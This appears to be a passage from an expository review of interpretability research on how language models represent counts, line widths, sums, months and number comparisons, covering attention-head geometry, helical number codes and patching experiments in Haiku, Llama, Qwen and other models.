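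When a boundary head attends to the newline, it copies a vector from there, scaled by the attention weight. As the line fills, the weight changes but the copied vector mostly stays the same, so the head's output moves back and forth along nearly a straight line. Three heads that write in different directions and peak at different distances can together trace a curve. In Haiku, two directions capture 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. One head's output changes most between 0 and 10 and between 15 and 20 characters, another's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Their sum spaces the distances fairly evenly. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted that there must be others to produce the curve.

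### Deciding whether the next word fits

Whether the next word fits on the line depends on its length as well as the number of characters remaining, because eight characters are enough for "tin" but not for "aluminum". About 90% of the way through the model's layers, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. Each set of averages forms a curve that bends only moderately, and the two curves lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

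This arrangement makes the decision easy for a linear reader. If r is the space remaining and n is the length of the next word, each combination is roughly a point (r, n) in a plane, and the word fits when r − n is at least zero. For "aluminum" the difference is 8 − 9 = −1, and for "tin" it is 8 − 4 = 4. The line r = n separates the words that fit from those that don't. In the full activation space this boundary is a hyperplane, and a single neuron can compute which side a point is on. If both counts added to the same coordinate, a reader could not distinguish a long word in a small space from a short word in a large one.

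When the researchers applied the hyperplane from the averages to real text, it had an AUC of 0.91, meaning a randomly chosen line break scored higher than a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. Part of the error comes from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word. The result shows that the information is in a convenient form, but the researchers drew the hyperplane themselves. They also believe words made of several tokens require something more complicated.

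Haiku also contains features that respond only when the likely next word is too long for the line. But it does not move the probability of every word that doesn't fit onto the newline. If it did, its predictions at the end of a line would, apart from that shift, resemble its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and the two are quite different.

### How attention heads build the count

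Attention heads also contribute four times as much as the MLPs do to constructing the count curve. The embedding already contains the length of each token, with the lengths arranged roughly in a circle. The heads in the first layer combine these lengths with a rough estimate of the count based on the number of tokens.

Attention head L0H1 gives all its attention to the last newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads it over the last four to eight tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so the head writes a count of around 16 characters while it attends to the newline. Once it stops attending to the newline, it writes a larger count, which is (4 + 8) × 4 = 48 characters if its attention covers eight tokens. The head adjusts this estimate upward for long tokens and downward for short ones.

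Each first-layer head's output lies nearly along a line, but the heads stop attending to the newline at different points, so their outputs sum to a curve. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97, because the second-layer heads read the first layer's estimate and refine it. A partly different set of heads computes the line width in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines, which usually differ, into one estimate of the line width.

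### Changing the count, and an illusion

Removing the six-dimensional count subspace from an early layer greatly increased Haiku's prediction error when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. The team then changed the count without removing it. In the aluminum example, they replaced the average activation for the true count, 42, with the average for another count c:

```
new activation = old activation − μ(42) + μ(c)
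```

They applied this substitution at the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers, adjusting the second-to-last token's count to match. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether Haiku predicted a line break. The same kind of substitution in the two dimensions that represent characters remaining also changed the prediction.

Like the weekday patches, these experiments show that later layers use the counts, but they do not show which operation compares them. The best evidence for the rotation comes from the weights. They imply that different heads should respond most at different distances from the end of the line, and the measured attention had this pattern. A more direct test of the rotation would be to change the offset in a head's QK matrix and check whether its attention peak moves by the same number of characters.

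Gurnee and colleagues also looked at the counting heads in ordinary text and found that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. As another test, they inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. This drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the predicted break. They call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

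In a repeat of the test with 180 two-character strings, most strings had a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few, mostly code symbols such as ">>" and "||", strongly disrupted the newline prediction. Strings that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to lower the newline's probability more. This correlation supports the proposed role of the heads, although a code symbol in the middle of a sentence may also affect the prediction in other ways.

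Later work confirmed that these heads do more than count. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined one of Haiku's line-width heads on a wide range of text. The head also connects the parts of words that the tokenizer has split, and it links the two tokens of years such as 1776, which Haiku receives as "1" and "776". The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Removing the whole head would therefore damage the other two behaviours as well as line breaking.

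### Reproductions in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the basic measurements in models whose weights are public, using text in lines of up to 150 characters. The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting line breaks and the layer where linear regression predicted the character count best:

| Model | Line-break accuracy | Best R² for the count | Layer |
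|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 |

All the models in the table except GPT-2 had smooth, ordered curves. The best layer was never among the first two, whereas Haiku has a precise count almost immediately. In these models, three directions held at least 94% of the variance, while six held 95% in Haiku. The data may explain part of this difference. Gurnee and colleagues varied the line width, but T-Tech used a single width of 150 characters. Its measurements therefore cannot separate the character count from the number of characters remaining, which was always 150 minus the count.

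The count is about equally easy to read from both Pythia models, yet the larger one predicts line breaks far more accurately. The count was much harder to read from Gemma-3-4B (R² of 0.491), but every model in its family reached at least 63.9% accuracy. A clear count is evidently not enough for good line breaking. The smaller Pythia may lack heads that compare the count with the width, but T-Tech did not examine attention heads, so this explanation is untested.

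In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing its three dimensions sharply increased the error in the position of line breaks, while removing three random dimensions did not. They then trained a small set of additional weights to move the activations onto a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks.

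The model needs the helix, but most of the improvement came from other changes made by training, not from a cleaner helix. When Todd and colleagues copied just the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying activations from later layers, or from another small subspace, recovered much of the improvement. Ordinary training also gave a better result than training on the shape, while hardly changing the helix. The helix's fit to the ideal shape rose from 0.69 to 0.73 with ordinary training, compared with 0.93 after training on the shape.

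None of this tests whether the open models rotate one curve onto another. The closest evidence comes from a larger Llama model and a different task.

### Counting down to the end of a sentence

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always produced the exact length for targets of up to ten words. In these prompts, the token "-word" follows the number. Replacing that token's activation with one from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence made the model ready to end the sentence early, but only if the replacement happened before about layer 18. Later tokens must therefore read the target length at about that layer.

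Three heads in layer 18 do most of this reading. One responds most in the earlier part of the sentence, another begins to respond in the middle, and the third peaks at the end. Their combined output grows as the target approaches. Their responses overlap like those of Haiku's boundary heads, but the unit here is words.

The same heads also work when the prompt states no length. Given two random strings of equal length and then a third, the model predicted that the third would end at the same length. Activations at the closing marks of the earlier strings carried this target length. When the researchers replaced those activations in prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model usually predicted that the third string would end close to the shorter length.

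For these strings, the heads' keys follow a curve as the target length changes, and their queries follow a similar curve as the current position changes. For two of the heads, the query at each position is most similar to the key for the same length. The third head matches early positions with longer lengths. All three share one set of keys, as groups of heads do in many recent models, so the difference in matching must come from the query weights. The similarities between queries and keys also show the ringing found in Haiku.

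This is good evidence that a second model makes the same kind of comparison, but it has two limits. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the curves only after the heads had applied their weights, so we know that the curves line up but not how much of that alignment the heads produce. The replacement experiments establish where the length information is, but they did not test the geometry, which was only observed.

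To find other uses of the heads, the team searched ordinary text and chat transcripts for places where the heads' output resembled its pattern near the end of a sentence. The examples they selected included the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, 64-character codes used to verify files, and cells in text tables.

A model's representation of remaining length can also look like a straight line. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) predicted the number of tokens left in a model's response from a single direction. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along that direction made its answers to mathematics problems longer or shorter. The representation could still be curved, since linear regression also predicts the count very well from Haiku's curved representation. If it is straight, this may be because a rough estimate of hundreds of tokens needs less precision than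 locating the end of a line.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves and heads in four other tasks. They measured how Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B represent the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in a table and the size of numbers. For each task, they averaged the activations for every value and applied each head's query weights. They then calculated a "twist" score:

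```
twist = 1 − correlation between the distances among the
            averages before and after the query weights
```

| Task | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table row | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
| Size of number | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

These are the highest scores of any head in each model. Bassi and Tomar conclude that the bracket representation is already in place when the heads read it, and that heads transform the representation of indentation, most strongly in Qwen. In Qwen's high-scoring heads for indentation, the values mostly stayed in order along the main direction after the transformation, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77. For numbers the correlation was at most 0.23, so those heads did not preserve the order of the values.

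A high score means that the head stretches, flattens or otherwise reshapes the arrangement, not that it rotates it in the sense used for Haiku. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so a head that only rotated a curve would score zero. The low scores for brackets could therefore come from heads that rotate the representation or from heads that read it unchanged.

The bracket representation is also a weak example of a curve. One direction accounts for over 90% of the variance, but in Gemma-2-2B the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and most of the variance separates them from depth 0. Linear classifiers identified depth with at least 99% accuracy on their training examples but only 53% to 57% on new ones. Bassi and Tomar say the shape is simple because a token's identity reveals its depth. This can be only approximately true, because an opening bracket is the same token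 at depth 1 and depth 6.

The evidence for construction is stronger for indentation. In Qwen, the share of variance along the main direction rises from 46% to as much as 98% in the middle layers, while in the two Gemma models it never exceeds 64%. Qwen is clearly reorganising the values, but this measurement does not show how much of this is due to the attention heads and how much to the MLPs.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced the components along the three main directions for each task with those from a token that had a different value. For indentation in Qwen, this lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 90% to 38%, while replacing the components along three random directions had almost no effect. The test shows where the information is, but not that the model's predictions depend on it, because the classifier is the researchers' own. They applied only the query weights, but a boundary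 head's alignment also involves the keys. It is still unknown whether any of these heads compares two curves, as Haiku's do.

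## How language models add numbers, months and hours

A circular code with a period of 10 can track the last digit of a sum, which wraps round after 9, although the sum itself does not. In 64 + 57 = 121, for example, 4 + 7 gives a last digit of 1. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for circular codes in three language models adding whole numbers from 0 to 99, each of which the models read as a single token. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the 10,000 problems correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

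### A helix with several periods

After GPT-J's first layer, the activations for different numbers contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also vary along a nearly straight line from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

```
a,   cos(2πa/T),  sin(2πa/T)    for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
```

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes a model's representation of a number as a generalised helix, in which several circles share one straight axis. The paper includes a period of 100 partly because it is strong in the data and partly because people count in base 10.

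The periods do different jobs. Suppose that a reader scores each candidate answer as in the clock algorithm, by the cosine of its angle from the correct answer, and gives the four circles equal weight:

| Candidate is off by | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.116 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.951 | −0.049 |
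| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.809 | 3.809 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circles with short periods easily separate neighbouring numbers, but the circle with period 100 barely does. Only the period-100 circle separates 21 from 31. No circle separates 21 from 121, so the model needs the straight axis or a longer period to tell them apart.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the last step, where the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10. A failure to carry does not explain the low answers, because they did not occur mainly when the last digits add up to ten or more.

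"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in an addition problem, then replacing the new number's activation with the helix fit for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete original activation, 6.13 for its first nine principal components, and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain the result.

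The helix does not capture everything GPT-J stores about a number. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the nine principal components worked better than the helix.

A straight line fits GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997, but adding along it is too imprecise to account for the model's accuracy at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted this line, added pairs of points on it, and looked for the nearest number. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right over 80% of the time.

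### From two numbers to their sum

In GPT-J, 11 attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then write a helix for a + b. Later MLPs, with help from five heads, convert this helix into scores for the possible answers.

Patching experiments support each step. At some layers, patching in a nine-parameter helix fitted for a + b restored the right answer better than patching in 27 principal components of the last token's activation. Patching in 20 of the model's 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching in all the heads, and patching in 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95% of the effect of patching in all the MLPs. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 affected the answer mainly through later layers, while those of MLPs 19 to 27 affected the logits more directly.

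The researchers also examined about 1% of the model's neurons. With all the other neurons fixed at their average values, the model still solved 80% of the problems. The researchers modelled each neuron's pre-activation as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real pre-activations with these fits kept about 75% of the performance. Neurons in MLPs 14 to 18 mostly read waves in a and b, while those in later MLPs mostly read waves in a + b.

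### Several operations can produce the same helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm, because its central step is to construct a circular code for a + b. But other algorithms can produce the same code. The pizza algorithm also ends with the cosine and sine of the summed angle, though their strength depends on a − b. Even a memorised table of sums could give its answers in this form. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they could not isolate the mechanism that builds the helix for a + b, and only hypothesise that it uses the angle-addition identities.

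Their neuron measurements don't settle the question either, because the published pizza network also has pre-activations that add a wave in a to a wave in b. In that network, the ReLU layer produces the wave in a + b without any earlier multiplication.

Their formula for the pre-activations also has no term in a − b, and the algorithms differ in how they depend on a − b. A more decisive test would measure the strength of the a + b code for individual pairs. For example, 23 and 48 are opposite each other on the circle with period 10. That circle should contribute almost nothing to the answer for this pair if the model averages the two points and doubles the angle, but as much as for any other pair if the model multiplies coordinates as the clock does.

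The evidence is weakest for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b affected the answer less than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model's gated MLPs allow a different algorithm.

### August plus six is fourteen

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February. It does this even though its activations for the months form a circle, so it could have reached February by rotating August's point half a turn.

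The model's mistakes suggest this. On a circle, counting four months on from November is no harder than from January. With months numbered from January as 1 and offsets of up to two years, the model was always right when the month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but only 55.0% of the time when the sum was larger. Accuracy likewise fell from 100% to 60.6% for hours and from 95.2% to 64.9% for weekdays. Larger sums tend to involve larger offsets, but even when offsets were limited to one cycle, most errors occurred when the answer had to wrap round.

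To locate the addition, Feucht and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to the last token of each prompt. They looked for subspaces of up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. For example, if one swaps the subspace for the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer December, two months after October. The table shows how often swaps just before or after the layer-18 MLP gave the predicted answer:

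| Task | Starting value, before MLP | Offset, before MLP | Answer, after MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After this MLP, the figure for the starting month falls by about 80 points. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in this MLP. In ordinary addition, the two numbers are harder to separate even before the MLP, which suggests that earlier layers have already begun to combine them.

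The researchers then looked for the circle of months and found it at the month's own token in many successive layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. On its own, this is weak evidence that earlier layers lack such a circle, because the researchers searched only the first five principal components and would have missed a small circle in other directions.

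### Moving a sum from one task to another

Patching between tasks gives much stronger evidence because it can distinguish a sum of 14 from the month February. Feucht and colleagues took the layer 18 activation from "six months after August" and patched the relevant subspace into unrelated problems of the form "a + b =". The model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8 (August's number), whereas we would expect 2 if the subspace held only the final month.

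Across all month prompts, the patched model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both correspond to March. The 60% includes answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the model never needs a hundreds digit when it counts months. The periods they found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle.

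Patching in the other direction also worked. The activation from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer February in a month prompt. On the month task, the accuracy of such patches was close to the model's normal accuracy, and on all three cyclic tasks it was at least 40%.

The base-10 account is better established for months and hours than for weekdays. To predict the results of patching on weekdays, Feucht and colleagues had to count Monday as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. These numberings are incompatible even on the shortest circles. The researchers say they do not understand the model's weekday numbering, which may be unclear because people have no standard one.

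These results change the interpretation of earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles of weekdays and months to solve these problems. Their patches moved a point around the circle, but this would also change the answer in a model that reads "August" from the circle, converts it to 8 and adds in base 10. Mistral may work differently, since Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B.

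If the model only has to look up a number for each day, it doesn't need points between the days. This fits Gupta and colleagues' evidence that Llama's weekday ring consists of seven separate states. In ordinary web text, too, they found that activations form seven clusters with largely empty space between them.

### Steering with probes from ordinary addition

Feucht and colleagues next tested whether the shared sum has a circular code. They trained linear probes only on problems of the form "a + b =" to predict the cosine and sine of the sum at every period from 1 to 150. The probes worked well for the base-10 periods. They showed the same circles when applied to prompts about months, weekdays and hours, although the natural periods for those tasks would be 12, 7 and 24.

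To steer the model towards a new sum n′, they moved its point in each probe's plane to the angle for n′:

```
new point = α r × ( cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T) )
```

Here r is the point's original distance from the centre and α is a scaling factor. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, setting n′ to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over many prompts, the model shifted most of its probability to the intended answers in all four tasks. Steering was less reliable on individual prompts. It worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

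The experiment also required α = 10, which puts the point ten times as far from the centre as normal. It therefore shows that these directions can control the answer, but not that they do so at their usual strength. The patches between tasks changed the answer with activations of normal size, so the learned subspaces probably contain parts of the sum that the probes miss. Later layers may also receive information about the original sum by other routes.

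### Twenty-eight neurons

Only a few neurons in the layer-18 MLP write strongly to the subspace for the sum. Feucht and colleagues measured what fraction of each neuron's output vector, by length, lies in that subspace. For ordinary addition, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. Sixteen neurons passed the same test for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these are among the 28, except one for hours.

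They then changed the neurons' activations and measured accuracy, using offsets of up to one cycle for the cyclic tasks:

| Task | Unchanged | Other layer-18 neurons set to zero | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
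| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

These neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to the answer in all four tasks. They also mattered when the researchers reworded the questions. Without them, the model still answers half of the hour questions correctly, far above chance, so other parts of the network must also contribute to the sum. Reversing the neurons' signs hurts performance more than removing them, because a reversed output vector points the opposite way on its circle and supports wrong answers.

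The 28 neurons form groups by period, and each neuron writes to the plane of the probe with the same period. For example, a neuron whose activation repeats every five steps of the sum writes to the plane of the period-5 probe. When only the 28 neurons remained active in the layer, most of the new errors in ordinary addition involved two large numbers, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

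### How a gated neuron multiplies two inputs

In Llama's gated MLP, each neuron multiplies two readings of the same activation, one of which (the gate) first passes through a smooth function called SiLU. Suppose that the gate reads a wave in a and the second reading is a wave in b. If we ignore SiLU for the moment, their product is

```
cos(wa − φ) cos(wb − ψ) = ½ cos(w(a+b) − φ − ψ)
                        + ½ cos(w(a−b) − φ + ψ)
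```

The first wave on the right depends only on the sum. The second is an unwanted by-product that neurons with suitable phases can together cancel.

SiLU distorts the product, but a pair of neurons can cancel the distortion exactly. SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)), so SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z. So if two neurons have opposite gates, opposite second readings and the same output vector, their outputs add up to the undistorted product.

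For "four hours after 18:00", take the circle with period 5, on which each hour is 72 degrees. The input 18 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Four ideal multiplying units, each of which could be such a pair, produce the following:

| Reading of 18 | Reading of 4 | Product | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos: −0.809 | cos: 0.309 | −0.250 | (1, 0) |
| sin: −0.588 | sin: −0.951 | 0.559 | (−1, 0) |
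| sin: −0.588 | cos: 0.309 | −0.182 | (0, 1) |
| cos: −0.809 | sin: −0.951 | 0.769 | (0, 1) |

The outputs add up to about (−0.81, 0.59), at 144 degrees. This is the position of 22 and every other number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The model needs other circles to narrow the answer down.

The trained neurons are less tidy, but they also work as a group. Feucht and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by its activation on this prompt and added the results for each period. On the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the totals pointed roughly to 22. Six neurons contribute to the total at period 5. In one of them, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second reading responds to offsets such as 6 and 11, which are one more than a multiple of five.

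The simplest case is the circle with period 2, where even numbers are at +1 and odd numbers at −1. Multiplying the values for two numbers gives the parity of their sum. Two of the 28 neurons track parity, and setting only these to zero moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

Feucht and colleagues call a neuron "split" if its two readings come from different inputs, and count 17 of the 28 as split in the hours task. Their criterion requires each reading to overlap at least 50% more with one input's subspace than with the other's. A neuron whose two readings both overlap mostly with the same input would also meet this criterion, so fewer than 17 neurons may multiply one input by the other.

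In the remaining neurons, and in all 28 neurons for ordinary addition, both readings respond to both inputs. If both readings contain the same sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, multiplying them approximately squares that sum, and squaring is one of the functions that can double a midpoint's angle in the pizza algorithm. A gated layer can therefore support either algorithm. The activation patterns show which inputs the neurons read, but telling the algorithms apart would also require comparing the phases of the neurons' readings with those of their outputs, or measuring how the result depends on a − b.

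### Training the model to have cleaner circles

Todd and colleagues used this account to improve Llama-3.1-8B's answers about months. They extended the questions to sums of up to 96, which the model answered correctly only 36.3% of the time. They then trained a small set of additional weights in an early layer on sums of up to 24. The training rewarded activations at layer 18 that placed the starting month and the offset at the ideal positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and never rewarded correct answers.

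With the best settings for each method, accuracy rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for the best version trained on correct answers. With settings chosen using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%.

The choice of planes and positions matters. Training on circles in random planes gave 28.4%, and assigning the values to the wrong positions on the correct circles gave 10.2%, both worse than no training. The exact shape matters less, since spacing the values evenly along straight lines gave 60.5% and using only circles with period 2 gave about 63%.

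The improvement comes mainly from a better representation of the sum, outside the planes that the training targeted, and not directly from the cleaner circles. When Todd and colleagues copied only the coordinates in the trained planes into the original model, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the coordinates along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 68.9%. Accuracy was still 60.5% when they replaced each prompt's values in those directions with the average for all prompts with the same sum, but it fell to 22.2% when they used the average for prompts with the same offset. Since the sum is already present at this point in the network, a cleaner copy of the two inputs may arrive too late to affect it.

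It is still unclear why the original model fails on large sums. Feucht and colleagues suspected the conversion from number to month, a step they did not analyse. For 63% of the month questions that the model got wrong, patching into an addition problem still produced the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October. But if the conversion were the only problem, extra weights in the later layers should be able to repair it. When Todd and colleagues trained on correct answers, adding weights to a single layer helped up to about layer 14 and had little effect after that. The original sum may be clear enough for the model to print as a number but too noisy for it to convert reliably into a month.

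## Components that read only one direction of a curve

To decide which of two numbers is larger, a model needs only their order, which a single direction can represent, whereas it needs circles to add numbers that wrap around. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traces how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, compares two numbers. Its activations for numbers lie on a curve, as in other models, but one direction for each number is enough to control the comparison.

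### Comparing two numbers in Qwen

The prompt gave an example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", and then asked for the maximum of two other numbers. Qwen answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. The researchers saved part of an activation from a run on one pair, such as 99 and 61, and inserted it into a run on 12 and 61. If the patch worked, the model answered 12 rather than 61 or 99, because the patch changed which position the model treated as holding the larger number, and the model output the number in that position. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patches with this result.

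Distributed alignment search found a direction u in layer 13, at the last digit of the first number, along which the activation's position rises with the number. Swapping only the coordinate along u produced the predicted answer in 94.0% of 400 test cases. Repeating the search from another starting point gave almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99). The direction of greatest variance, which PCA would have picked, had little effect.

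Head 14 of layer 14 then copies the first number to the second number's position. It attends there whatever the first number is, and it writes the number along a new direction, v₁. The second number already lies along another direction, v₂, and the residual stream adds the two:

```
x = f₁(y₁) v₁ + f₂(y₂) v₂
```

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, and f₁ and f₂ are nonlinear functions that increase with them. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is −0.08, so the directions are nearly perpendicular and each pair of numbers has its own point in a plane. A straight line in this plane separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the space left on a line of text and the length of the next word in much the same way.

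The table gives the IIA for patches at each stage, scored on the first digit of the answer:

| What the patch replaced | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction u, layer 13, at the first number | 94.0% | – |
| Whole layer-13 activation, at the first number | 7.2% | – |
| v₁, in head 14's output | 46.0% | 0% |
| v₁, in the stream before the layer-14 MLP | 71.0% | – |
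| v₂, in layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂ | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole layer-14 activation | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| One direction after the layer-15 MLP | 100% | 65.5% |

The plane has only two of the stream's 3,584 dimensions, yet patching it works almost as well as patching the whole layer-14 activation. Patching the plane is also more selective. Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, and when Hindupur and colleagues scored the full answer for changes to the second number, patching the plane still reached 94.0%, while patching the whole activation fell to 11.5%. In one case the saved run contained 70 where the current run had 33, and patching the whole activation made the model answer 30, with the 3 from 33 and the 0 from 70. The whole activation evidently carries the number's digits as well as its size, while the plane carries mainly the size.

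The 7.2% in the second row is harder to explain. The whole layer-13 activation includes the coordinate along u, so if u alone changes the answer and the whole activation does not, the rest of the activation must counteract it. The direction can control the answer, but this doesn't show that it does so by itself in a normal run. Distributed alignment search can also find directions that change the output by a route the model rarely uses. The researchers acknowledge this and point to the head and neurons they found downstream as additional evidence.

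### From local comparisons to a global one

Qwen compares the two numbers using MLP neurons in two successive layers, although a linear reader could compare them in the plane in one step. The relevant neurons in layer 14 are gated, and each responds only in part of the plane because its gate is open only for some combinations of numbers. Some of these neurons detect that a number falls within a certain range or that the two numbers are close together, and others compare the numbers within such a range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results and write the overall result along a single direction. Across the whole range, they are positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is.

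To test this path, the researchers estimated how much each of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs affected the answer. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, ranked in the top 20 both when the first number changed and when the second did. When the researchers patched the plane again but froze these 12 neurons at their unpatched values, the patch was significantly less effective, so part of the plane's influence on the answer passes through them. The test does not show that Qwen would fail without these neurons, since other parts of the network might compensate.

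The patching experiments used only pairs of numbers with different first digits, at least 10 apart, so comparing the tens digits was enough for every pair. Qwen can also tell 47 from 48, but the experiments do not show whether it uses the same direction for such close pairs, where the finer resolution of a curve would help most.

Given three numbers, Qwen checks at each one whether it is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 20, it would mark 70 but not 20. At the third number's position, three directions represent the three numbers, and neurons make local comparisons in the space those directions span. The second number has little influence there because the model has already compared it with the first. At the end of the prompt, a head in layer 20 attends to the position of the maximum. The researchers suggest that the model selects the most recent number marked as the largest so far, but they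 have not traced this step. The evidence for three numbers is also weaker, because patches for the first or second number shifted the logits in the predicted direction but almost never changed the answer. The team therefore measured the logit shift instead of IIA.

Other models do not always use a direction that encodes size. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, recovered numbers from a single linear projection in several smaller open models, with a relative error of about 2.3% on synthetic text. When asked to compare those numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, the same models were right only 50% to 70% of the time.

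The effect of pushing activations along one direction also depends on the layer. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) pushed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations along a direction that predicts the logarithm of a number while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In layer 5, this changed the answer's probability by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as random directions did. In layer 23, where the distances between number representations fitted a logarithmic scale best, the push had only 1.2 times the effect of random directions. These effects are small, and the later layer may use size in a way that pushing along one direction does not reveal.

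### Separating order from identity

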